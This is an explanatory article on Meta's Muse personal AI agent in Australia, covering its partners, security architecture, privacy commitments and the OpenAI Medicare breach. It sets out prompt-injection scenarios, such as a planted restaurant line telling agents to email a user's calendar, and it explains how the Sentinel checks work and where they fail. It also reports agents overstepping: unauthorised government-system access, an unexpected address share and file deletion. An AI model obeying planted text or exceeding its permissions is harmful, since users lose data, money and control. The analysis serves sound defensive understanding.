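# Meta's Muse AI agent in Australia: the November 2026 launch, its local connectors and the disputes over privacy and purchases

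## What Muse is and how it came to Australia

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, opened Muse to adults in Australia on 18 November 2026. Muse is a personal AI agent, meaning software that uses a language model to answer questions and take actions such as sending an email or placing an order. Nine Australian businesses signed on as partners, including the online retailer Kogan, the stationery chain Officeworks and the ticket seller Ticketek. Their features are arriving in stages, some after the launch.

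Australians can use Muse on iPhones and Android phones, at muse.ai and in a Mac app, with Meta's AI glasses to follow, according to Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget*, published on launch day. Meta says that Muse is free for most of what people need, and it sells subscriptions to those who want more. The Dynamic Business article mentions the Australian subscriptions but not their prices. In the United States, they cost US$20 and US$100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that "the vast majority of users" should manage within the free tier, and that the subscriptions help to cover the computing costs of the heaviest users.

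It is less clear whether Australians can use Muse on WhatsApp. Manifest Media's *Meta launches Muse AI agent* (2026) noted that Americans could message Muse there from the start, and people in the UK can do so too. But Dynamic Business does not include WhatsApp in its list of Australian platforms. The list may be incomplete, or Meta may have held the feature back. For now, Australians will probably need the app or the website.

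At the US launch Muse carried no advertising, and Wang said that the company was exploring "commerce opportunities". On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, as reported by Bell (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. That is an ambitious target, because those apps make a great deal of money from advertising. If most people stay on the free tier and Muse stays free of ads, much of the revenue would presumably have to come from what people buy through it, though Meta could add advertising later. That possibility gives Australian shoppers a reason to care how Muse chooses between sellers.

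### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

Suppose someone wants to have dinner with three friends next week. A chatbot can suggest restaurants and draft the invitation, but the person has to check the calendar, book the table, paste the draft into an email and send it. Muse, with access to the right accounts, can look for a free evening in the calendar, reserve a table through the booking service OpenTable and write the email in Gmail. It waits for the person's approval before sending the email.

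The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government body, describes agentic AI in much the same terms. Dynamic Business paraphrases its definition as AI that connects to software systems and can reason, plan and act without a person approving each step. Most of the trouble comes from this lack of approval, since an agent that never asked permission would spend money and send messages based on its best guess at what the user wanted. But requiring approval at every step would save the user hardly any work.

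The links to the calendar, OpenTable and Gmail in this example are connectors, which let Muse read from or act in outside services. Australians can connect Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts, Instagram and OpenTable, and they can limit what each link allows, for instance by letting Muse read email but not send it. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the person's accounts are in the same Accounts Centre, Meta's shared settings page for its own services. One shopping connector finds products from merchants that use Shopify, a platform for online stores, and can take the chosen items through checkout. Another compares concert and sports tickets on Ticketmaster. Muse also has its own web browser, which the user can watch as it works.

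Before taking some of these actions, Muse shows an approval request, a prompt to allow or refuse that action. Meta says these requests appear before every purchase and before sensitive actions such as sending an email. Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without a new request. Users can also limit permission to a single task or transaction, or to a set period.

Muse is an agent that combines a language model, Muse Spark, with the browser, the connectors and the permissions. Muse Spark interprets a request and works out what to do. Meta released it earlier in 2026, alongside a model called Muse Glimmer, according to Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026). In *Save the Date*, an invitation to its September developer conference, Meta called Muse Spark the start of a new series of models for its own products and a first step toward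 "personal superintelligence". Wang explains that phrase in fairly everyday terms, as AI that helps people reach their goals, pursue their passions and build things they otherwise never would have.

Muse looks like a text conversation. Users can name the agent, give it an avatar, adjust how it talks and speak to it aloud. A feature called Spaces turns a user's description of an idea into a custom page, such as a shopping hub. Unlike earlier assistants, Muse can keep working on something over a long period and can start a conversation itself. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's American launch post, describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas".

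Programmers were already using similar agents, such as OpenClaw, but Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) called Muse one of the first from a major technology company for the mass market. Rival personal agents include Grok Bot and OpenAI's dots.

### The rollout, and how many people use it

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, for people aged 18 and over. ChannelNews' *Meta's New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* reported that Meta had not set a date for Australia. Canada came next, on 18 September, when Meta posted on X that Muse had "made it to Canada" and asked where it should go next (Blake, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*). Australia followed on 18 November. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) reported the British launch on 24 November, with support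 for local retailers and travel services. Meta announced the European Union launch on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026).

In the month and a half to 21 October, four weeks before the Australian launch, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The figure counts sign-ups, so it includes people who tried Muse once and never came back.

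The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on internal company data its reporters reviewed, gives a better measure of use. Within weeks of the American launch, more than 4 million people were using Muse in some way each week, and more than 3 million of them were giving it at least one prompt. Dividing 3 million by the 10 million accounts would not give a reliable retention rate, because the two counts may come from different weeks and the number of accounts was growing quickly. The figures do indicate that several million North Americans were using Muse regularly before it reached Australia, and that the number of accounts overstates the number of regular users. However, a weekly prompt could be a question that any chatbot would have answered, and the figures don't measure how often people let Muse buy something.

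Australian businesses had been slow to take up agents. In a monthly survey for the National AI Centre, 43% of small and medium-sized firms reported some use of AI between December 2025 and February 2026, and the centre said that agentic AI remained largely untapped. Among firms with no plans to adopt AI, around 65% cited distrust of its decisions or a strong preference for keeping people in control. Critics of Muse raise the same concern about control. In a separate Deloitte Access Economics survey of more than 1,000 firms, about two thirds used AI. Both surveys predate Muse and reflect the answers of business owners, so they are weak evidence of what shoppers will do.

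### The Medicare breach

Muse also launched at an awkward time, eight days after the Australian government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. An AI agent not made by Meta had prompted that decision.

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a government website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent by having it research public spending on medicines. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and file names, and OpenAI said it had no indication that the agent had reached anyone's personal details (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). In late September, investigators were still working out the full extent of the agent's activity.

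OpenAI did not tell the government about the Medicare breach until September, and the delay did as much political damage as the breach itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" while conceding that its direct effects were minor. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were delays and worries in Canberra too.

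By 25 September, officials were considering a law-enforcement response and new AI laws from 2027, possibly including a duty on AI companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Under the firmer plans announced on 10 November, the new regulator would have the power to impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breach mandatory safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government rapidly of cybersecurity incidents. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks.

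The government also said it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. One is that agencies consider reforming the criminal law. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity and home affairs, said the law had to keep up with how the technology "is able to act".

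The plan has gaps. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese cited national security as the reason. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, he did not answer directly. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people who could test the models and investigate serious incidents.

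The OpenAI incident and the planned penalties have less to do with Muse than the timing suggests. OpenAI's agent was on a test run when it got into a system it should not have entered, whereas Muse is a consumer product that works in accounts its user has opened to it. According to Information Age, the planned penalties concern safety obligations, independent checks and security incidents. They will not help someone whose agent orders the wrong size of shoe, who has to rely on existing consumer and payments law. In both cases, though, an agent can do something that nobody intended, and the people affected may find out late.

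### Who holds which view

Meta presents Muse as an agent that its user controls. Each user gets their own computer in Meta's cloud, called the Muse Secure VM, and a separate system called Sentinel checks the agent's outgoing actions against that user's permissions. The Australian partners mostly talk about convenience and reaching customers, and some expect to win business when software compares offers for customers.

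Privacy experts are warier. Within weeks of the American launch, they were raising concerns about how Muse handles data, Global News reported in *Meta's AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears. What to know* (2026). British data regulators are also watching it closely. Consumer experts worry more about the purchases.

The two camps disagree on four points, including how Meta uses personal data and whether an agent chooses well between sellers. By default, Meta can use the queries people send to its models, and users who object have to switch this off. Shoppers who see only the agent's final suggestion can hardly judge how well it chose.

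A complaint covered by an American news site in September illustrates the dispute over approval requests. Matt Robb had asked Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. According to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), Muse agreed a price with a buyer, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on ones Robb had already given. The second possibility is arguably more troubling, because it would mean that Robb was surprised even though the controls worked as Meta designed them.

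When Muse buys the wrong thing, the shopper, the seller, the bank or Meta has to bear the loss. Australia's rules on faulty goods and mistaken payments date from a time when people made their purchases themselves.

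## Meta's case: an agent its user controls

Meta's argument starts with the access a personal agent needs to be useful. An agent can't find a free evening without reading the user's calendar, and if it can't send anything, the user has to finish the job. The technology news site SiliconANGLE noted that Muse has to connect to people's email, calendars, finances, health apps and smart homes to do everything Meta has in mind. Mark Zuckerberg wants it to go at least that far. In a 6,500-word essay in August 2026, he wrote that everyone will have an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on their behalf. Critics derided the essay as fantastical, according to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Still, its premise that an agent needs access to people's information is hard to dispute.

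Access on that scale is dangerous, as Meta acknowledges. Tarek Sheasha is a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built Muse. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), he recalls that Meta's staff gave the agent their inboxes, their calendars and a command line and let it run unattended, which "didn't always work out as planned". Axios reported that a rival agent, OpenClaw, deleted files from the Mac of another Meta employee, Summer Yue, after she gave it access to her email.

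Sheasha expects any agent of this kind to keep making mistakes, however good its language model. He also expects attacks through the data it reads. The usual form is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or an email and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. Meta trained Muse's model to detect this, but did not design the system to rely on the training working every time. Sheasha says engineers should "assume the agent may be under attack and limit the potential damage". That seems right, because nobody yet knows how to train a model that never follows a planted instruction, and a system that needs one is unsafe.

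Meta had reasoned this way before it launched Muse. In October 2025 it published the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline for developers dealing with prompt injection. Under the rule, until models can reliably resist planted instructions, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading material that a stranger could have written, reaching private data, and acting on the outside world. An agent with all three needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check, because it could read a malicious email, look up something private and send it to the attacker. Muse has all three and would be little use without them, so it needs supervision by Meta's own rule. Most of its design is an attempt to provide that without asking the user about everything.

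### A computer for each user, with a wall inside it

Each user's Muse Secure VM is a virtual machine, a computer that exists as software on Meta's servers but has its own storage and processing power. It holds the agent and the user's data, so Muse can keep working after the user closes the phone app, which connects directly to the VM. Meta says no other user's agent can access the VM.

A second barrier inside the machine separates the agent, its tools and its working files from the rest of the system. Sheasha calls this sealed-off area the runtime cell. An attacker who took control of the agent and gained full administrator rights inside the cell would still have only an ordinary user's rights on the rest of the machine. The cell has its own file system and network connection, and it blocks some of the requests that programs can normally make to the core of the operating system. Meta keeps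 the safety software and the more sensitive data outside the cell. The cell is the part an attacker is most likely to take over, because Muse opens web pages and emails from strangers there.

One of the safety services outside the cell inspects everything that passes between the agent and its language model. It looks for prompt injection and other threats using a separate set of models and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious. This layer makes attacks rarer, but classifiers miss some, and the layers behind it have to deal with those.

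Muse can also write its own tools, including connectors to services that Meta has not covered, if those services let programs connect to them. For its ready-made connectors, Meta worked with each provider and wrote detailed instructions for the agent. Connectors that Muse writes itself presumably don't get this preparation, but they still have to send their traffic through Sentinel, which is a good argument for putting the controls around the agent instead of in each tool.

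### Passwords that Muse can use but not see

Meta keeps credentials in secure storage, including passwords that the user types into Muse's browser. Muse can use these credentials to log in to accounts without seeing them. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026), the system uses surrogate tokens in place of the real credentials. Presumably the agent puts a token in its request, and a service outside the cell replaces it with the real password as the request goes out.

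An attacker who tricked Muse into revealing all the data it held would get some tokens but no passwords. Payment works similarly, with a single-use card number in place of the user's own.

However, hiding the password does not stop an attacker from getting Muse to use it. If Muse is logged in to Gmail, a planted instruction could make it forward an email without anyone learning the password. The agent's use of its access therefore has to be checked, and Meta uses Sentinel to do this.

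### Sentinel, permissions and approval requests

Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as the agent but outside the cell, and the agent cannot override it. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel checks permissions from both the user and Meta's system, and can allow an action, block it or ask the user.

The approval request goes straight to the user without passing through the language model, according to David Singleton, the division's vice president of engineering for consumer products. If the agent wrote its own requests, an attacker who had taken it over could get the user to approve a harmful action by describing it as harmless.

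Users can grant permission to read and to write separately, and can limit how long a permission lasts. Someone could let Muse send email while it organises a party and have that permission expire afterwards.

Read-only access is safer, but it still exposes the agent to private information and to text planted by an attacker. If Muse has no write access to email, the attacker cannot use that account to send anything, but the planted text can still get in, and Muse may have other ways of sending information. Even a request for a web page can leak data, because an attacker can hide it in the address. Sentinel therefore has to check all outgoing traffic, including actions that look like reading.

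Muse does not ask for approval of every action. Meta executives told Axios they were mindful that people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. Users can change a permission or disconnect a service at any time, and an audit trail lists what Muse has done and what it plans to do.

### An illustration: one restaurant booking

The following invented example is based on Meta's description of the parts. Priya, who lives in Melbourne, has connected Google Calendar, Gmail and OpenTable to Muse. She lets it read and change her calendar and search for restaurants, but has not given it standing permission to book tables or send email. She asks it to find a table for four near Fitzroy one evening next week and put the dinner in her calendar.

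Her message goes from her phone to her virtual machine, and the agent passes it to the language model. The model runs elsewhere, so her words leave the virtual machine at the first step.

Muse then requests next week's events from Google Calendar. Sentinel finds that Priya has already allowed this, so it doesn't ask her for approval. Muse cannot see her Google password. Priya wanted it to check which evenings were free, but it can also see what her events are, including a medical appointment on Tuesday and a job interview she has told nobody about.

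When Muse looks for tables on OpenTable, it reads restaurant descriptions written by other people. One of these could contain a planted line telling AI agents to email the user's calendar to an outside address. If the classifiers miss it and the model follows it, Muse will try to send the email. Sentinel will find no permission for that and will either block it or ask Priya to approve an email she never requested. She can refuse, but by then the defence may depend on her reading a prompt on her phone while she is busy.

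A milder attack might work better. If the planted text only led Muse to rank this restaurant as the best in Fitzroy, the booking would be the kind of action Priya had asked for. Sentinel checks whether the user has permitted an action, and booking a poorly chosen restaurant would still be within Priya's permission.

Muse suggests Thursday at 7.30 and Priya agrees. Reserving the table changes something in an outside service, so it counts as writing, and Sentinel asks her to approve it. If she had authorised bookings for this task in advance, Muse would probably have booked it without asking. But if the restaurant takes a deposit, the booking is also a purchase, and Meta says Muse checks with the user before every purchase.

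Muse then adds the dinner to the calendar, which Priya's permissions already allow. If she also wants it to email her friends, she gets a second request. Afterwards she can review the steps in the audit trail. In total, she has answered one or two prompts, while Muse has read a week of her personal information and several pages of text written by strangers.

The booking also depends on a company that neither Priya nor Meta controls. According to Axios, OpenTable's rival Resy has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

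### What Meta promises about data

These controls govern what Muse does for its user, but the user depends mostly on Meta's commitments about what the company does with the data.

| Subject | What Meta has said |
|---|---|
| Advertising in Muse | There was none at launch. |
| Ad targeting | Muse does not share conversations, or the data in the virtual machine, with Meta's ad systems. |
| Training | By default, Meta can use the queries people send to its models. Users can opt out. |
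| Data leaving the machine | "Limited data" goes out when necessary to run the language model and for telemetry, meaning technical reports on how the system is working. |
| Access by Meta | Company policy bars Meta from accessing users' Muse data, though access is technically possible. |
| Memory | Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. |
| Identifying details | The launch post contains no commitment to remove them before training. |
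| Deletion | The launch post sets no period after which Meta deletes data. |

Meta's commitment on ad targeting is firmer than its statement that Muse has no advertising, which only describes the situation in September. Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) treated the ad-targeting commitment as one of the main promises of the launch. The commitment covers the virtual machine's data as well as conversations, but it does not obviously cover what a shop learns from a purchase and passes on to Meta, which is one of several gaps that interest critics.

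The scope of the training default is less clear. Axios described it as covering "queries" to Meta's models, while Meta's launch post refers to a person's "interactions". Neither word makes clear whether the default covers the text of an email that Muse's model reads in order to summarise it. The email's sender, who may never have heard of Muse, has no setting to opt out.

"Forget" is also ambiguous. Meta applies it to things that Muse has learned about the user. Removing a fact from the agent's memory may stop it from coming up again, but does not necessarily erase the conversation it came from, or any copy that Meta has already used for training. Meta may cover deletion and identifying details in its privacy policy rather than in the launch post, where most people would look first.

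Users also have to distinguish between several settings. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) describes three choices for Europeans: what Muse can read, whether Meta can use their conversations to improve its models, and whether to approve a particular email or purchase. Australians have the same kinds of choice. Someone who is strict about approvals could still leave training switched on without realising the two settings are independent.

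### The version that Meta could not read

Singleton has acknowledged that policy, not technology, keeps Meta out of users' machines. A policy can change, and an employee can break it. To address this, Meta is developing a second version, Muse Confidential VM, with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal. The new version would encrypt the whole machine, including the conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta could not get in.

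Encrypting stored data is routine, but data is harder to protect while a computer is working on it, because a program normally has to decrypt it first. Confidential computing is an attempt to solve that problem. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes it as a set of technologies from processor makers that isolate a computation in a secure area of the processor. Other software on the same computer, including the cloud operator's own operating system, cannot read the data in that area.

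With this approach, the user has to trust the processor maker and the code inside the secure area, but no longer everyone who runs the server. The user also needs a way to confirm that the remote machine is running the right code. Meta therefore plans to give selected security firms access to the source code for regular audits. It will also publish the finished program files and a public log so that people can check what they are connecting to.

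Meta has allowed a similar outside check before, when the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system that summarises WhatsApp messages. NCC Group confirmed that the system did not keep user data after processing. It also reviewed the source code and found no way around the limits on what Meta could use the data for. It did find several minor weaknesses, and it noted that the guarantees depended mainly on technology from the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. The result is fairly good for Meta, but it does not carry over to Muse, because summarising messages is a much narrower job than running an agent that browses the web and logs in to other companies' services.

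The language model has to process the conversation to answer, so Meta can keep its promise only if the servers that run the model have the same protection. Encryption also would not make Muse better at its tasks, and it could still make mistakes such as booking the wrong night.

In September Meta was aiming to release Confidential VM before the end of 2026, but the release was still unconfirmed in early December. Until Meta announces otherwise, Australians should assume they have the ordinary Secure VM, which Meta is technically able to open.

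### What people outside Meta have been able to check

Nearly everything known about the design comes from Meta. Sheasha's post is detailed enough for specialists to examine, but it describes the system as it was on 8 September, and Meta has continued to develop it. In October, Meta outlined safeguards for newer models meant to help agents remember details and work through complex tasks, according to Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

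Before the launch, Meta tested Muse on its own staff, set AI agents to attack it and ran a private bug bounty, a scheme that pays security researchers for reporting flaws. On launch day it opened the bounty to anyone. The programme pays up to US$300,000 for a valid report, including up to US$130,000 for a prompt injection that works against one user. These sums are large enough to give a skilled attacker a reason to go to Meta instead of a criminal buyer. They also suggest that Meta expects some attacks to work. However, a bounty cannot measure how often attacks succeed, which is what a user would most like to know.

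Two flaws that became public in the first month suggest where the design is weak. The first was in the isolation of the virtual machine, which everything else depends on. It allowed a "VM escape", in which someone breaks out of a virtual machine into the systems around it, and could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta rushed to fix the flaw immediately before the launch, according to Koebler's *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026). The fix came in time, but a barrier with so serious a flaw that close to launch may well have others.

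On 21 September, Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the second flaw, which was in the Mac app. It let malicious software already running on a person's Mac take control of their Muse agent. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*).

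The Mac flaw is arguably the more instructive of the two, because the attacker did not need to get past any of the protections in Meta's cloud. Sentinel is meant to protect people from an agent that misbehaves, and it can do less about an intruder who gives the agent orders in the user's name. The attacker did need access to the Mac first, and malware with that access can already do a lot of damage, but Muse gives it a route to accounts and devices beyond the Mac.

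Each new way of reaching Muse adds another place where such a flaw could occur. Sheasha's launch-day description covers the phone apps and the website. By the time Muse arrived in Australia, it also had a Mac app and a Chrome sidebar, which 200,000 people were using, according to Constantin's *Meta Muse lands in a Chrome sidebar* (2026). Columbus found that corporate security teams had no central way to see what Muse could access, so an Australian company may not know that an employee has connected a work account.

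Users can check some of Meta's claims by watching the browser as it works, reading the audit trail and seeing whether an approval request appears before a purchase. An auditor or regulator with access to Meta's systems would have to check whether conversations stay out of the ad systems and whether opting out keeps users' data out of training.

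## What the nine Australian partners connect, and why they joined

Meta signed up nine partners for Muse in Australia: Kogan, MECCA, Officeworks and ShopBack in shopping, Domain and realestate.com.au in property, Ticketek in tickets, SWEAT in fitness and Canva in design. Will Easton, Meta's managing director for Australia and New Zealand, said Muse would take over tasks for people, "from finding and buying the perfect gift to planning and booking a holiday", Dynamic Business reported.

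The Australian partners are more useful for buying a gift than for booking a holiday, since none of them is an airline or a hotel company. Singapore's partners include Singapore Airlines, the travel sites Agoda, Klook and Trip.com, and the big online marketplaces Shopee and Lazada (Koh, 2026, *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore*). Australians who want Muse to book a flight will probably have to rely on its web browser.

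Muse does not strictly need connectors, because its browser can use many websites whose owners have no deal with Meta, but browsing is error-prone. When Koh tested Muse in Singapore, it booked a restaurant easily but failed to cancel, because it tried to log in to an account that did not exist on the booking platform Chope. It also suggested a restaurant that had recently closed, because Google's details were out of date. A connector that draws on a company's own records should make such mistakes rarer.

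### Finding something and buying it

Some connectors only retrieve information, such as a list of flats for rent in Brunswick, while others let Muse complete a transaction. The difference matters because a poor order costs the user money, not just the minute wasted on a poor search result. Launch announcements tend not to make clear which kind a partner offers, because "help with shopping" could mean either.

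Of the general connectors, which don't depend on the local partners, Shopify's does the most because it covers both search and purchase. According to RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent*, Muse searches Shopify Catalog for suitable products, which the customer can then buy in the app with Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. OpenTable's connector also completes a task, but Meta presents Ticketmaster's only as a way to find and compare tickets.

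The Google and Instagram connectors let Muse use the user's own information, including posts they have saved on Instagram. Instagram, Facebook and Threads connect automatically if they share an Accounts Centre, so some users will start with three connections they didn't set up individually.

The nine partners' features are arriving in stages, which makes it harder to tell how much they can do. The verb tense in an executive's statement is often the best evidence of what worked on 18 November, but it is weak evidence.

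| Partner | What it brings to Muse | Finding or buying | Status at launch, judging by the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogan | Products to compare on features and price | Comparison; checkout not mentioned | Unclear |
| MECCA | Beauty products | Meta speaks of buying, MECCA of discovery | Unclear |
| Officeworks | Supplies for school, business and projects | Discovery and "access" | Probably still to come |
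| ShopBack | Shopping offers and cashback | Finding; the sale happens at another shop | Possibly live |
| Domain | Homes and suburb information | Finding | Possibly live |
| realestate.com.au | Homes to buy or rent | Finding | Apparently live |
| Ticketek | Events and tickets | Finding and booking | Unclear |
| SWEAT | Fitness programs | Not stated | Unclear |
| Canva | Invitations, social media images and presentations | Neither; it makes designs | Probably live, and offered worldwide |

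### The four shopping partners

Kogan's chief marketing officer, Karl Winther, was the most enthusiastic of the retailers. He said that agents like Muse compare products on "specs, features and price, not hype", and that "the more people compare, the more customers we win". A discount retailer would naturally hope so, but his claim assumes that Muse does compare products this way, which researchers can test. Winther did not promise in this statement that people would be able to pay Kogan without leaving the app.

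Meta speaks of buying from MECCA, a chain of beauty stores, while Sarah Kearney, MECCA's chief loyalty officer, said the partnership would help customers "explore and discover beauty with ease". Both descriptions could be right if buying comes later, or if Meta is counting purchases that Muse makes through its browser. If the connector does only what Kearney described, someone looking for a birthday present will get suggestions from Muse and then pay at MECCA's own checkout.

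Her statement is also in some tension with Winther's. She said that MECCA would bring "curation, personalisation and expertise" to Muse, which are reasons other than price to choose a shop. If agents compare products the way Winther expects, MECCA will have to put its staff's knowledge into a form that software takes into account, or compete on price for brands that other shops also sell.

Officeworks is the most tentative of the four. Its chief customer officer, Andy Mossop, said the company was "looking forward to exploring" how AI could help customers find and get what they need. He didn't describe a working feature, so the company presumably didn't have one yet.

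ShopBack runs a cashback service, which gives members back part of what they spend at other shops. Its chief product officer, Justin Lee, said the company had always gone where its members shop and "now that includes their AI agent". Members usually start from ShopBack's app or website, so the shop knows who sent them and pays ShopBack a commission. If Muse went directly to the shop, the member could lose the cashback and ShopBack could lose the commission, which gives ShopBack a strong reason to join. ShopBack is also on Singapore's list, and Meta is adding the connections gradually there too.

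### Homes, tickets, workouts and invitations

The property sites mainly use Muse to help people find information. Jonathan Swift, chief product officer of REA Group, which owns realestate.com.au, said that Australians can "now" use Muse to find "accurate and up-to-date property listings". This is the clearest claim by any of the partners that a feature is already working. Domain's president, Jason Pellegrino, also mentioned suburb information and said that Muse could help people to "get going on their property journey".

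These connectors could become more useful when combined with the general ones. Suppose a renter asks for a two-bedroom flat near a train line for under $700 a week. Muse could gather listings from both sites, remove the duplicates, check the inspection times against the renter's calendar and draft an email to the real estate agent. This would save more work than a search on either site, though neither Swift nor Pellegrino promised all of it, and Muse would still have to ask before sending the email.

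Ticketek's chief customer and product officer, Karen Chapple, talked about fans being able to "find and book more easily". Booking goes further than what Meta says about Ticketmaster, but Chapple was describing a general benefit and did not say that people could already book through Muse. Having both ticket sellers helps because a large Australian venue usually sells its tickets through one company, so an agent that could search only Ticketmaster would miss many concerts.

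SWEAT, which sells workout programs through an app, has revealed the least. Its chief executive, Damien Mavroudis, said in a statement published by Dynamic Business that SWEAT already uses AI to improve the experience for members and to develop new offerings, but he didn't say there what members could ask Muse to do. An obvious feature would be fitting workouts around a member's calendar.

Canva, the Sydney design company, offers its connector worldwide, not only in Australia. People can create designs with it, whereas most of the other connectors are for searching. Bryant Lee, Canva's head of partnerships, gave the examples of a dinner party invitation, a social media image and a presentation based on notes from a customer meeting. The presentation example is aimed at people at work, although most of Meta's launch material is about household matters such as holidays and refunds. It would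 also involve giving Muse notes about the customer's business.

### Why the partners want to be easy for an agent to use

ShopBack's Lee gave the most practical reason for joining. He said the web was designed for human readers, so agents have more trouble finding good information there. A person on a product page can easily tell the sale price from the old price, or notice that only the blue version is in stock. Software reading the same page has to work this out from the layout and can get it wrong. A connector can supply the price, size and stock level as labelled data. This gives the company some control over the product information the agent receives, and makes the shopper less likely to get a wrong price.

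Companies also want to reach customers earlier, because someone who asks Muse for gift ideas may settle on a product before visiting any shop's website. Some of the retail experts in CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* called this a "natural evolution from search". By then Muse was at the top of the US App Store. The marketing news site PPC Land called Meta the third large company to send AI shopping agents to online stores, after Google and Microsoft. A retailer that prepares its product data for one of them has probably done much of the work of joining the others.

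A fear of being left out is behind this. Before Muse launched anywhere, Williams (2026), in *Get found or get left behind*, told Australian property professionals to take up generative engine optimisation, which means preparing online material so that AI systems find and mention it, or "slowly be forgotten". Retailers have had similar warnings. In a study of 2,000 websites summarised in eCommerceNews' *Meta stories*, the median brand appeared in 16% of the answers from AI search tools, and only 6% included a link. These figures help explain the worry but are less useful for predicting what Muse will do, because the study covered tools that answer questions, and a company with its own connector to Muse has a more direct route to the customer.

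The timing added some urgency, because Muse reached Australia nine days before Black Friday. eCommerceNews put expected spending over that sales weekend at a record $7.2 billion. But features that arrived after the launch may have missed the weekend.

Kogan has a further reason to join, which Winther did not mention. The local marketplaces Catch and MyDeal have closed, and Kogan is under pressure as Australians spend more with global companies, according to Pattern's *Amazon, Temu and Shein to Dominate Australia's Marketplace Sector* (2026). Pattern advises brands on selling through online marketplaces, so it has an interest in exaggerating that pressure, but the closures are real. Koh lists Amazon among the companies that block outside agents. If the block extends to Amazon's Australian site, it will be harder for Muse to buy from Amazon than from Kogan, which would give Kogan an advantage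 unrelated to its prices.

The two property sites also have to watch each other, because they compete for the same listings and home seekers. If only one had joined, Muse would have sent people there. REA Group is also building its own AI, and in August it announced five features meant to make listings more engaging and searches more efficient (Crotty (2026), in *REA bets on AI assistance to bolster property search*). It has also hired its first chief AI officer, a long-time AI leader at the jobs site Seek (iTnews, *REA Group finds its first chief AI officer*). So REA is trying to give people a reason to search on its own site while supplying listings to an agent that could make the visit unnecessary. This looks like a sensible hedge, since REA doesn't yet know whether people will prefer to search on its site or through an agent.

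Chapple gave a different reason, which Ticketek's customers may like less. She said easier booking would bring venues and content owners "stronger demand, richer data and more ways to reach audiences", but did not explain what the richer data would be. It could be just more sales records, or it could include what fans asked for but did not buy, which would help a promoter decide where to send a tour.

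### Meta between the business and its customer

The partners accept a commercial risk in return. A shop that sells through its own website can see which products a customer looked at and abandoned, suggest something to go with the one in the basket, and invite the customer to join a loyalty program. If the customer shops through Muse, the shop may receive only a search request and, if the customer buys, an order. The customer's reasons and the names of the competitors Muse compared stay in the customer's conversation with Muse.

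For realestate.com.au and Domain, the risk is to a central part of their income. Both charge for more prominent listings, which people see as they scroll through results. If Muse returns the five homes that best fit the renter's request, a place at the top of the page is worth less. Muse could keep the paid order, but it would then give its user worse advice. The sites may hope that people will start a search in Muse and still visit them to look at the photographs, which is roughly how Pellegrino describes it.

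Businesses also have little say in how Muse treats them. At the American launch, Meta named no way for a business to appear in Muse, gain preference, pay for placement or opt out, as the marketing agency Relevant Audience pointed out in *Meta launches Muse, an AI agent that books, fills forms and buys*. The Australian partnerships give nine companies a way to appear, but don't settle what happens if Meta later starts to charge. Zuckerberg already expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, and a retailer that depended on Muse for a large share of its orders would find it hard to refuse to pay.

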